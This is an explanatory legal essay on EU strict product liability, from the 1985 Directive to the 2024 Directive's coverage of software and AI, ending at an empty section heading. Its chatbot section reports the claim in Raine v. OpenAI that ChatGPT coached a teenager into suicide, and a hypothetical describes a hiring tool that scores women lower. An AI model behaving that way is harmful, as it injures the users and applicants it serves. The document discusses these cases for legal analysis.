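# EU strict product liability, from the 1985 Directive to software and AI

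## The 1985 Directive and its development-risks defence

Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) has governed product liability in the European Union since 1985. It makes producers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects in their products, whether or not they were careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) replaces it for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 Directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Since victims can sue for up to ten years after a product's release, courts will probably still be applying it in the mid-2030s.

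A directive is a law that requires member states to achieve a result but lets each choose how, normally by passing its own statute, a step called transposition. An injured person therefore sues under national law in a national court. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the directive only when a national court sends it a question or the European Commission, the EU's executive, sues a member state. The deadline for transposing the 1985 Directive was 30 July 1988. *Directive 85/374/EEC concerning liability for defective products* (White, 2017) recounts that several states missed it, with Ireland passing its statute only in 1991 and the Commission taking France to court.

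Under fault-based liability, a victim must show that the defendant broke a duty of care, through negligence or on purpose. This is hard to show against a manufacturer, because the evidence of what its engineers knew and which tests they skipped is usually in its own files. Under strict liability, the producer is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU version still stops well short of insuring customers against all accidents, since the victim has to prove that the product had a defect and the producer can rely on a short list of defences.

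The thalidomide disaster showed the need for change. Doctors had prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused malformations in their children. White notes that victims had difficulty obtaining compensation under fault-based law. American law provided a model. The Supreme Court of California adopted strict product liability in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* in 1963, and two years later the principle entered section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law.

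Trade was the other motive. The Council of the European Communities opened *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) by complaining that differing national rules distorted competition and affected the movement of goods. In *Commission v France* (2002), the Court of Justice relied on this trade purpose to hold that the Directive is a measure of maximum harmonisation, so member states' rules may be neither stricter nor laxer than its text except where it allows them to differ. France could no longer hold shops liable on the same terms as manufacturers. White regards the ruling as arguably inevitable, and as a step backwards for consumers.

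### What the victim proves and what the producer can answer

The core of the 1985 Directive is Article 1, a single sentence that makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Most of the rest of the Directive defines the terms used in that sentence.

Article 3 defines "producer" broadly to include the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a component or raw material, a company that puts its own brand on someone else's goods, and whoever imports the product into the EU. A supplier also counts as the producer if nobody can identify the actual one and the supplier does not name its source within a reasonable time. If several of them are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one (Article 5). "Product" means movable goods and electricity. The European Parliament and the Council added unprocessed farm produce in 1999 after a series of food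 scares. It was never certain whether the definition covered software.

Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect". Judges take all the circumstances into account, including how the producer presented the product, what use they could reasonably expect, and when they put it into circulation. A safer model that comes out later does not by itself make the earlier one defective. The test also does not cover whether the product works well, which is a matter for sales law.

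The test is vague, and judges have had to work out what it requires. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), which White describes, a manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers could degrade and cut the power without warning. The risk of failure was between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. The Court of Justice held that patients are entitled to expect such a high level of safety from pacemakers that a court may treat every one in the group as defective, without proof that the claimant's own was failing. The cost of the operation to replace it counted as damage. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues, who compare thirteen European legal systems in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, note that whether judges may also weigh a product's risks against its benefits has long been debated.

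Once the victim has proved all this, the producer can still escape under Article 7 by proving one of six things:

- it did not put the product into circulation;
- the defect probably arose afterwards;
- it neither made the product for sale or other economic purposes nor made or distributed it in the course of business;
- the defect results from compliance with mandatory public rules;
- scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not reveal the defect;
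- as the maker of a component, it can trace the defect to the design of the larger product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

The fifth of these is the development-risks defence.

Article 9 allows compensation for death, personal injury, and damage to property other than the defective product itself. The property must be of a kind meant for private use, and the victim must have used it mainly in that way. Article 9 does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property. It also excludes property damage below a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), now 500 euros. In some member states, a victim whose property loss exceeds 500 euros recovers all of it, while France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain subtract 500 euros from every award for property damage.

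A victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity (Article 10). Under Article 11, the right to sue expires ten years after the producer put the individual item into circulation, unless proceedings have already begun. The ten-year limit is severe for victims of slow-acting harm. In 2002, a French court held UCB Pharma liable to a woman whose cancer it traced to distilbene, a drug her mother had taken in 1968 to prevent a miscarriage. The court applied older French law; under the 1985 Directive, the claim would have expired around 1978.

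Article 16 lets a member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap must be at least 70 million ECU. Germany, Portugal and Spain initially adopted one.

### The defence for defects that nobody could discover

Under Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough, when the product was put into circulation, "to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Knowledge gained after that date does not count against the producer, even if it emerges soon afterwards.

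The Commission's first draft made producers liable for development risks in its first article, and opposition to this held up the law for years. The compromise put the development-risks defence into Article 7 and, in Article 15, allowed any member state to refuse it. A state that wanted to drop the defence later had to notify the Commission and might have to wait nine months, or longer if the Commission proposed a change for the whole Community. Article 15 also required the Council to decide after ten years whether to repeal the defence, which remained in place.

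*Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues), which the Fondazione Rosselli completed for the Commission in 2004, found that ten of the then fifteen member states had kept the defence for all products. Hungary, which joined the EU that year, later appeared among the states with an exception.

| Member state | Products for which the producer cannot use the defence |
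|---|---|
| Finland, Luxembourg | All products |
| Spain | Medicines and food for human consumption |
| France | Products derived from the human body |
| Hungary | Medicines |
| Germany | Medicines, under a separate drug law of 1976 |

Some of these exceptions were responses to national disasters. Germany acted after thalidomide, and France after hospitals gave patients contaminated blood. France also tried to deny the defence to any producer that learned of a defect within ten years of releasing a product and failed to recall it or take other proper steps. The Court of Justice rejected that rule in 2002, holding that a state may remove the defence but may not change its conditions.

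Producers defend the clause mainly as a way to protect innovation. They argue that a company can estimate the cost of dangers it knows about but not of those that science cannot yet reveal, so without the defence it will keep to familiar designs. Insurance offers little help, because insurers need some record of past losses to set a premium, and development risks are rare, severe and without precedent. Alaimo and colleagues thought there would probably be no market for such cover in the industries that most needed it. Some defenders add that society benefits from new products and should therefore carry their unknown risks.

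Consumer organisations answer that without liability the loss falls on whoever happened to take the drug, not on society as a whole. Unlike an injured patient, a producer can spread the cost over the price of every unit it sells. They also object that the defence weakens strict liability, because excusing a producer when nobody could have known of the defect moves the inquiry back towards what the producer ought to have known.

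The defence's effect on research is also disputed. The defence rewards a company for keeping up with existing knowledge but gives it little reason to extend that knowledge. The problem is worse in a concentrated industry, where the companies hold most of the knowledge about their products and a company that investigates a suspected danger may lose the defence by doing so. However, the threat of damages cannot make a producer avoid a danger that no feasible research would have uncovered, and in such cases liability works only as insurance. Courts must decide in hindsight whether feasible research would have uncovered the danger, which is difficult. To address the incentive problem, Alaimo and colleagues suggested a middle course, in which a producer would lose the defence if it had been negligent in looking for unknown risks, though they conceded that courts would find such negligence hard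 to establish. They also proposed an EU compensation fund, with public and private money, for victims whom the defence leaves uncompensated.

### How courts narrowed it

The leading judgment on the defence is *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gave producers a defence if a producer of similar goods could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because it made the defence depend on what a reasonable company in that industry would have done. The European Court of Justice dismissed the action. No British court had yet misread the Act, and the Act required judges to construe it in line with the 1985 Directive.

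In reaching that result, however, the judges set a demanding standard. A producer cannot rely on the usual practice of its industry, because the relevant knowledge includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge" in any field. What the particular producer knew is also irrelevant, since the law presumes it to be informed of the objective state of science. The only limit in the producer's favour is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of that finding, but it could be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal. The European Court of Justice left national courts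 to work out what "accessible" means between these extremes.

It also left open when knowledge "enables" discovery. One scholar quoted by Alaimo and colleagues would refuse the defence wherever the technical means of finding the defect existed. That test could be harsh, as thalidomide shows. Researchers began testing the drug on pregnant animals only after the harm had appeared, and then needed time to find a species that showed the effect. The means of discovery had existed from the start, but nobody had thought to use them that way.

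Cases about infected blood tested the defence hardest. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had contracted hepatitis C from blood and blood products sued in the English High Court. Medical science knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but the suppliers could not detect it in an individual bag. The judge rejected the defence. Alaimo and colleagues report his reasoning that Article 7(e) protects producers only against unknown risks, and that a risk stops being a development risk once knowledge of it is accessible anywhere outside "Manchuria". A producer that keeps supplying the product after that is liable if the risk causes harm.

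The Amsterdam District Court had decided the other way in 1999, accepting the defence in *Hartman v Stichting Sanquin Bloedvoorziening*, where a patient had received blood infected with HIV. The supplier had carried out the two required tests. The court held that it did not have to run a third, experimental test for which the equipment was not yet available, and that the small remaining risk of infection was not general knowledge.

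The decisions differ partly on the facts, since the English judge took the risk as known and the Dutch court did not. But the Dutch court also gave weight to the lack of a test, which would be irrelevant on the English reasoning, because a supplier that knows some bags are infected cannot use the defence just by showing that it could not tell which. If the English view is right, the defence covers a new kind of danger but never a known failure rate, so it would rarely apply. In their workshop slides, *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, Calderini and Cantamessa, two of the Rosselli researchers, likewise remarked that the narrow interpretation seemed to leave the defence with little practical value to producers. The conflict remained unresolved when White wrote in 2017, and no national court had by then asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 7(e).

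### Evidence on how the regime has worked

The Rosselli researchers investigated what would happen if the EU abolished the defence. They sent questionnaires to 291 companies, consumer groups, insurers, ministries and legal experts, and received 89 replies, only 24 of them from the 162 companies and trade associations. They filled some of the gaps with telephone interviews and two workshops. Respondents scored statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). On the claim that removing the defence would prevent companies from innovating, producers averaged +1.30 and consumer groups −0.64. On the claim that development risk is impossible to insure, the averages were +1.10 and −1.00. With so few replies, these averages show little more than the positions of two lobbies.

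Companies' behaviour is more informative than their statements. About 94 per cent of producers took no special measures when exporting to countries without the defence. Insurers asked their clients about exports to North America but not about exports to Finland or Luxembourg. Rough estimates from interviews put the cost of insuring exports to the United States at two to ten times that for other destinations, which the researchers attributed mainly to American court procedure. Finland, which did not allow the defence at all, ranked among Europe's most innovative economies, although it sold much of its output in countries where the defence applied.

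Alaimo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the EU should keep the defence and that abolishing it would be extremely costly. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledged having no evidence that the defence's absence in particular countries or industries had significantly hindered innovation, and they based their case for keeping it on economic theory and on interviews with companies that stood to pay if it were abolished. They could not have measured the effect anyway, because the two countries without the defence were too small for statistical comparison, large companies sold across all the national regimes at once, and settlements were secret.

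For the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), a contractor's network of lawyers searched for judgments in all 28 member states and found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, rising from 30 a year to 59. Victims won 476 of them, or about 60 per cent. Of the claims that failed, 32 per cent failed because the victim could not prove the defect, 21 per cent because the victim could not prove the causal link, and 4 per cent, or twelve cases, because of the development-risks defence. Countries that had restricted or dropped the defence had only marginally more claims per person.

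Judging by these numbers, the burden of proof seems to matter far more to victims than the defence does. But a court need not consider the defence until the victim has proved a defect, so courts would probably consider it more often if defects were easier to prove, as the European Commission observed. The count of cases is also certainly too low, because the French databases left out first-instance judgments and other countries' databases were incomplete too. By the evaluation's estimate, only 32 per cent of disputes ended in court, while 46 per cent were settled by direct negotiation, generally on confidential terms.

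Costs were even harder to measure. Court fees, excluding payments to lawyers and expert witnesses, ranged from under 200 euros in Belgium, Estonia and Sweden to over 1,000 euros in Hungary and Slovakia. The contractor approached more than 400 organisations in a targeted survey and received 26 complete responses. With so few responses and no data from before the 1985 Directive, the Commission could not reliably estimate the regime's costs or benefits, or say how victims would have fared without it.

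It was favourable overall but called for clearer concepts of product, damage and defect. It had almost no evidence on new digital technology. The search found only one claim, from a Bulgarian who wanted about 800 euros for data lost when an external hard disk failed. The claim was unsuccessful because the owner could not prove that the data had ever been on the disk.

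## The 2024 Directive: software and AI as products

The 1985 Directive suited objects that were finished when they left the factory. Software fitted poorly into its category of movable goods, especially when a customer downloaded it or used it online. The Directive also tied most of its tests to the moment when the producer put the product into circulation, so a company that broke a working device with an update two years later could argue that the defect arose afterwards. Victims also had to show what was wrong with the product, which was difficult with machine-learning systems because their behaviour comes from patterns in training data, not from written rules that an expert witness could read.

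*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on liability for defective products, settles whether software is a product. Article 4 lists it as one, alongside electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as the design for a 3D-printed part. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do. According to recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer by subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A digital service also counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system.

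Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code on a public repository is therefore not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the code into a product it sells is. Software is not exempt merely because it is free of charge. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will have to decide whether the release is part of its business.

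### Damage and defect

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers property unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop used for both work and leisure now qualifies. The Directive removes the 500-euro threshold. Victims can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data, but not if they used the data for work, even partly. National law determines whether they receive compensation for pain and suffering.

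The 2024 Directive does not cover many of the harms that people associate with AI. Pure economic loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability on their own, so an applicant rejected by a faulty credit-scoring system has no claim under the Directive. Member states may no longer cap a producer's total liability. The right to compensation still expires after ten years, but victims whose injuries are slow to appear now have 25 years.

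Article 7 keeps the old test of defect and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the product's ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effects of other devices connected to it, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. According to recital 31, a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough on its own to make it safe.

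The 2024 Directive also changes the date at which courts judge a product's safety. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, that date is when its control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, and its control extends to components and changes that it authorises or consents to. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer in control is liable if the lack of a necessary security update makes its product unsafe. A company could therefore try to limit its liability by closing its update channel early, unless other EU law requires it to keep the channel open.

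### Who is liable

Article 8 makes the product's manufacturer liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component that the product's manufacturer integrated or allowed others to integrate. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can sue the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods it does not own. A distributor is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, is the seller.

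Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as the manufacturer of the modified product. Liability is joint, so the victim can recover full compensation from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. A company that uses a small software firm's component can agree to waive this right against the firm, but the waiver does not affect the victim's claim.

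### Information, software and chatbot advice

In December 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who kept it on her ankle for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A defect has to lie in the characteristics of the product itself, and the bad advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the printed paper. The advice was a service, which the 1985 Directive did not cover, and the paper was only its medium. The reader could still try a claim based on fault.

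The 2024 Directive keeps this distinction, stating in Recital 13 that information is not a product and that the rules do not apply to the content of e-books and media files. But a chatbot is software, and if it tells a user to leave horseradish on for three hours, the harm comes from text that would create no strict liability if a newspaper printed it.

*KRONE* probably does not protect a chatbot's developer. A newspaper is the same object whatever advice it prints, whereas a chatbot generates its advice by running, and its tendency to give dangerous answers depends on how the developer trained and tested it. That tendency looks like a characteristic of the product. However, the Court also reasoned that liability for services belongs in separate legislation, and a developer could argue that answering questions is a service.

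The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to distinguish products from services by who primarily uses the software. Software is a product if the customer uses it as a tool, but the offering is a service if the provider uses the software to deliver something else. On that test, a companion chatbot for consumers would clearly be a product. Even where the offering is a service, the Institute argues that a provider that wrote its own software might be liable as the manufacturer of that software, or that the service might count as a component of the app through which customers reach it. It concedes that the Court of Justice may find either argument too far-fetched.

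Causation is a separate obstacle, because advice does harm only when someone acts on it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, an American case that the Institute cites, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. In a similar European case, death would plainly be covered damage, but the family would still have to link it to a defect through a human decision, and national law governs much of that question. Other areas of law may more readily hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a German court prohibited a company from repeating its chatbot's false claims and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

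### How a victim proves the case

Under the 2024 Directive, victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Most of the failed claims in the 2018 evaluation failed on this requirement. The Directive changes the help available to victims in proving their case, which comes in stages.

Under Article 9 of the 2024 Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The defendant can likewise request evidence from the claimant.

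Article 10 provides rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court treats as proved unless the other side disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle that explodes. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

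If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows the presumed fact to be likely. This rule matters most for AI. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Such a claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or describe the system's characteristics. The defendant can contest the difficulties and rebut the presumption. The required likelihood remains unclear, although the recital indicates that it is lower than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand.

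The presumption for breaches of safety rules connects liability to the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems but gives victims no general right to damages. If a developer breaches an AI Act requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the victim can use the breach to establish a defect. According to Recital 46, the presumption also covers products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation. In 2026, however, the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from that August. Until those duties apply, victims cannot use breaches of them to establish a defect. They can still rely on other safety legislation and on the other presumptions, but in an AI case that will often mean arguing that proof is excessively difficult rather than showing that the system lacks required logging.

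### The development-risks defence after the sale

Article 11 keeps the development-risks defence but extends the period over which knowledge is assessed. The producer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A producer could read "or" as allowing it to choose the earlier date, which would make the extension pointless. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control and repeats the demanding standard of knowledge from the 1997 judgment against the United Kingdom. If courts follow the recital, a company that keeps updating its product must also keep up with the science.

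A developer may still be able to use the defence in Article 11 when its AI system does something that nobody foresaw. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This suggests that the defence is unavailable, but the recital explains the test of defect in Article 7, not the defence, and cannot override an article.

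Whether the development risk defence is available for AI will probably depend on how broadly courts describe the risk. Machine-learning systems are known to behave unpredictably at times. A court that follows the English hepatitis C judgment and treats "unpredictable behaviour" as the known risk would never allow the defence for AI. A court could instead ask, as the Dutch court did with infected blood, whether anyone could have discovered the particular flaw. The developer would then have to show that no available test would have exposed it. The defence might cover a wholly new type of failure, but it would seldom cover ordinary ones, such as a model giving wrong instructions in an unusual situation, because more testing could usually have found them.

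Member states can still exclude the development risk defence, but on tighter terms. Article 18 lets them keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A state could try to exclude the defence for AI in medical devices, for example, but it would have to justify the choice and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

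### An example: the heating controller

A household buys a smart heating controller in 2027, imported from a manufacturer outside the EU. In 2028 the manufacturer releases a faulty update to the AI that regulates the boiler, and the system overheats and starts a fire. The fire destroys furniture worth €12,000, the family's digital photos, which cost €600 to recover, and some work files. The owner develops a medically certified psychological condition and needs €2,000 of therapy. The table compares this claim with one for the same model sold in 2025, which the 1985 Directive would govern.

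| Loss | Controller sold in 2027 (2024 Directive) | Controller sold in 2025 (1985 Directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture, €12,000 | €12,000 | €12,000, or €11,500 where the state deducts €500 |
| Recovery of family photos, €600 | €600 | Doubtful, since data may not count as property |
| Work files | Nothing | Nothing |
| Therapy, €2,000 | €2,000 | Depends on whether national law treats the condition as personal injury |
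| Likely award | €14,600 | Probably nothing, because the defect arose after the sale |

The last row matters most. Under the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably appeared with the update, after the controller went into circulation. The owner might reply that the update was a defective product, but would then have to persuade the court that software is a product. The 2024 Directive generally keeps this defence but withdraws it where the defect comes from software, including an update, within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer supplied this update, so it could not use the defence.

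The importer cannot use the defence either, although it had no part in the update. The owner would therefore naturally sue the importer, which could then try to recover the €14,600 from the manufacturer. If a separate firm wrote the faulty AI component with the manufacturer's consent, the owner could sue that firm too. The award would shrink if the owner had negligently ignored a later update that fixed the fault.

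The owner should also be able to prove the claim. The owner can ask for the update records and test results, and the court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose them. Even if the defendant does disclose them, overheating in normal use may count as an obvious malfunction, and fire is a typical result of overheating. The development-risks defence looks weak, since testing the update on a boiler would probably have revealed the problem.

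Owners of older controllers can sometimes rely on the 2024 Directive instead of the 1985 one. Under recital 40, if an update substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as newly supplied on the day of the change. But the change must generally both go beyond what the manufacturer foresaw in its original risk assessment and increase the danger or change its nature, so a routine update that goes wrong would often not qualify.

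### Transposition and national differences

As originally worded, the 2024 Directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to those placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The EU corrected this on 7 May 2026 by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026" (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

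Member states must transpose the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss the deadline. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had draft laws. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps but had not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

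Germany has since joined the states that are ready. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government promulgated it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 9 December and is the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. Austria is behind, with a ministry draft through public consultation but no government bill yet sent to parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026).

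The 2024 Directive is a measure of maximum harmonisation, but it leaves some choices to the states, and a few are testing how far those choices go. Lanphear and colleagues describe these differences in the laws and drafts they reviewed:

- Finland and Hungary still restrict the development-risks defence much as they did under the 1985 Directive. Germany keeps it, except for products of genetic engineering.
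- Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on excessive difficulties, which would arguably make the presumptions easier to obtain.
- Denmark wants to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.
- Some states are writing new rules on disclosure, while others rely on their existing procedure.

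The Finnish and Swedish change is the most doubtful, since nothing in the 2024 Directive expressly allows states to alter that threshold. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may encourage forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country with the most favourable rules. The scope for this is limited because, under the EU's conflict-of-laws rules, the law of the victim's home country usually governs a product liability claim if the product was on sale there, wherever the court sits. A victim in Spain could not obtain the Finnish presumption simply by suing in Helsinki. The choice of court can still affect disclosure, because courts generally follow their own procedure.

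### What a victim can do when a state is late

If the heating controller's owner lives in a state that has still not transposed the 2024 Directive in 2028, the old national statute remains in force. The owner cannot rely on the Directive on its own against the importer, because the Court of Justice has long held that a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private parties. A directive can bind a public body, but that would help the owner only if the defendant were one.

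However, the national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording permits. A judge could probably interpret "movable" to include software, but would find it much harder to interpret away an explicit clause that exempts the producer from liability for defects arising after the sale. In this example, that clause would decide the case.

The owner could then claim the loss from the state. The Court of Justice held in *Francovich* (1991) that a state must compensate people who suffer loss because it failed to transpose a directive meant to give them rights, and in *Dillenkofer* (1996) that failing to transpose a directive at all by the deadline is a sufficiently serious breach. The owner would still have to prove the product liability case, now against the state, to show that timely transposition would have brought the €14,600. The owner could also sue the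 seller in contract or the manufacturer in negligence, since Article 2 of the 2024 Directive does not affect those claims.

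## The AI Liability Directive: proposal, withdrawal and calls for its return

The 2024 Directive does not apply to an employer or a bank that uses a non-defective AI system carelessly, and it does not cover losses such as a missed salary. Between 2020 and 2025 the EU institutions worked on a second law for such cases and then abandoned it.

### Parliament asks for strict liability

The European Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) requested a regulation, which applies in every member state without transposition, and attached a full draft. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

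The draft placed liability on the operator of an AI system, who, like a car owner, controls a risk to other people. An operator was anyone who had some control over that risk and benefited from running the system. The term also covered a company that continuously supplied the system's data and technical support, unless the 1985 Directive already applied to it. Operators of systems on an official list of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable. Victims would not have needed to prove a defect, which product liability requires, and operators could not have defended themselves by arguing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have had to carry insurance.

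In exchange, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss. Each cap covered the combined claims of all victims of a single operation of the system. If a listed autonomous bus had killed ten people in one crash, their families would have shared at most €2 million. For AI outside the list, liability stayed fault-based, but the operator had to prove it was not at fault.

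### The Commission's milder proposal

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) kept fault as the basis of every claim and left the burden of proving it on the victim. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also thought that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale, and it postponed the question of strict liability to a review five years after the transposition deadline.

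National law would still have defined fault and the losses that could be compensated. The proposal could therefore have applied to any type of damage and any victim, including companies. Member states could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants, which the maximum harmonisation of product liability generally forbids.

The proposal would have changed the rules on proof. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that a careless act caused an injury. When the act causes injury through an AI system, the victim must first show that the carelessness led the system to produce a particular output, which may be impossible for someone who cannot see how the system works.

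Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The order could go to the system's provider (usually its developer) or to its user, meaning a business that runs it, such as an employer. A victim could apply before suing anyone, but only after asking for the evidence and being refused, and had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible. Once a case had begun, a court could order disclosure from someone outside the case only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. Disclosure was subject to the same limits as in the 2024 Directive, including protection for trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this.

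Article 4 created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. It applied only if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be the breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output. Running a system outside its permitted area could satisfy this condition, but failing to register it with an authority could not.
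- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

Further rules depended on the system and the defendant.

| Claim | Further rule for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system | The claimant had to prove a breach of AI Act requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action |
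| Against the user of a high-risk system | Fault included ignoring the instructions for use or feeding the system irrelevant data |
| Any claim over a high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise |
| Any claim over another AI system | The presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove |
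| Against a private individual using AI | The presumption applied only if that person had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set |

Even then, the defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to score job applications and automatically reject the lowest. The developer trained it on past hiring records that were mostly of men, and it gives women lower scores. A qualified woman loses the chance of a job. She cannot claim compensation under the 2024 Directive, which covers neither pure economic loss nor discrimination.

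The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so under the proposal she could have asked the employer and the developer for the relevant records and, if they refused, gone to court. She would first have had to show that her claim was plausible, perhaps with figures on whom the employer had interviewed. If the records showed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality requirements, she would have proved the developer's fault. It is reasonably likely that unbalanced data influenced her score, and the score led to the automatic rejection. The court would then have presumed that the bad data produced her low score unless the developer showed otherwise.

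Her claim would have been weaker if a recruiter had read the score and then rejected her. Recital 15 excluded damage from a human assessment where the AI system only advised, and many employers use such tools that way. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggested that courts could have narrowed this exclusion by disregarding the human step where the AI system's advice had substantially shaped the decision, drawing on *Schufa*, a data-protection case on credit scores.

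The example also slightly overstates the proposal's benefit, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once the facts suggest discrimination. The proposal would have helped the applicant mostly by giving her access to records and a better case against the developer. A better case was useful only where national law let her recover lost earnings from a company with which she had no contract.

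### Too weak, or unnecessary

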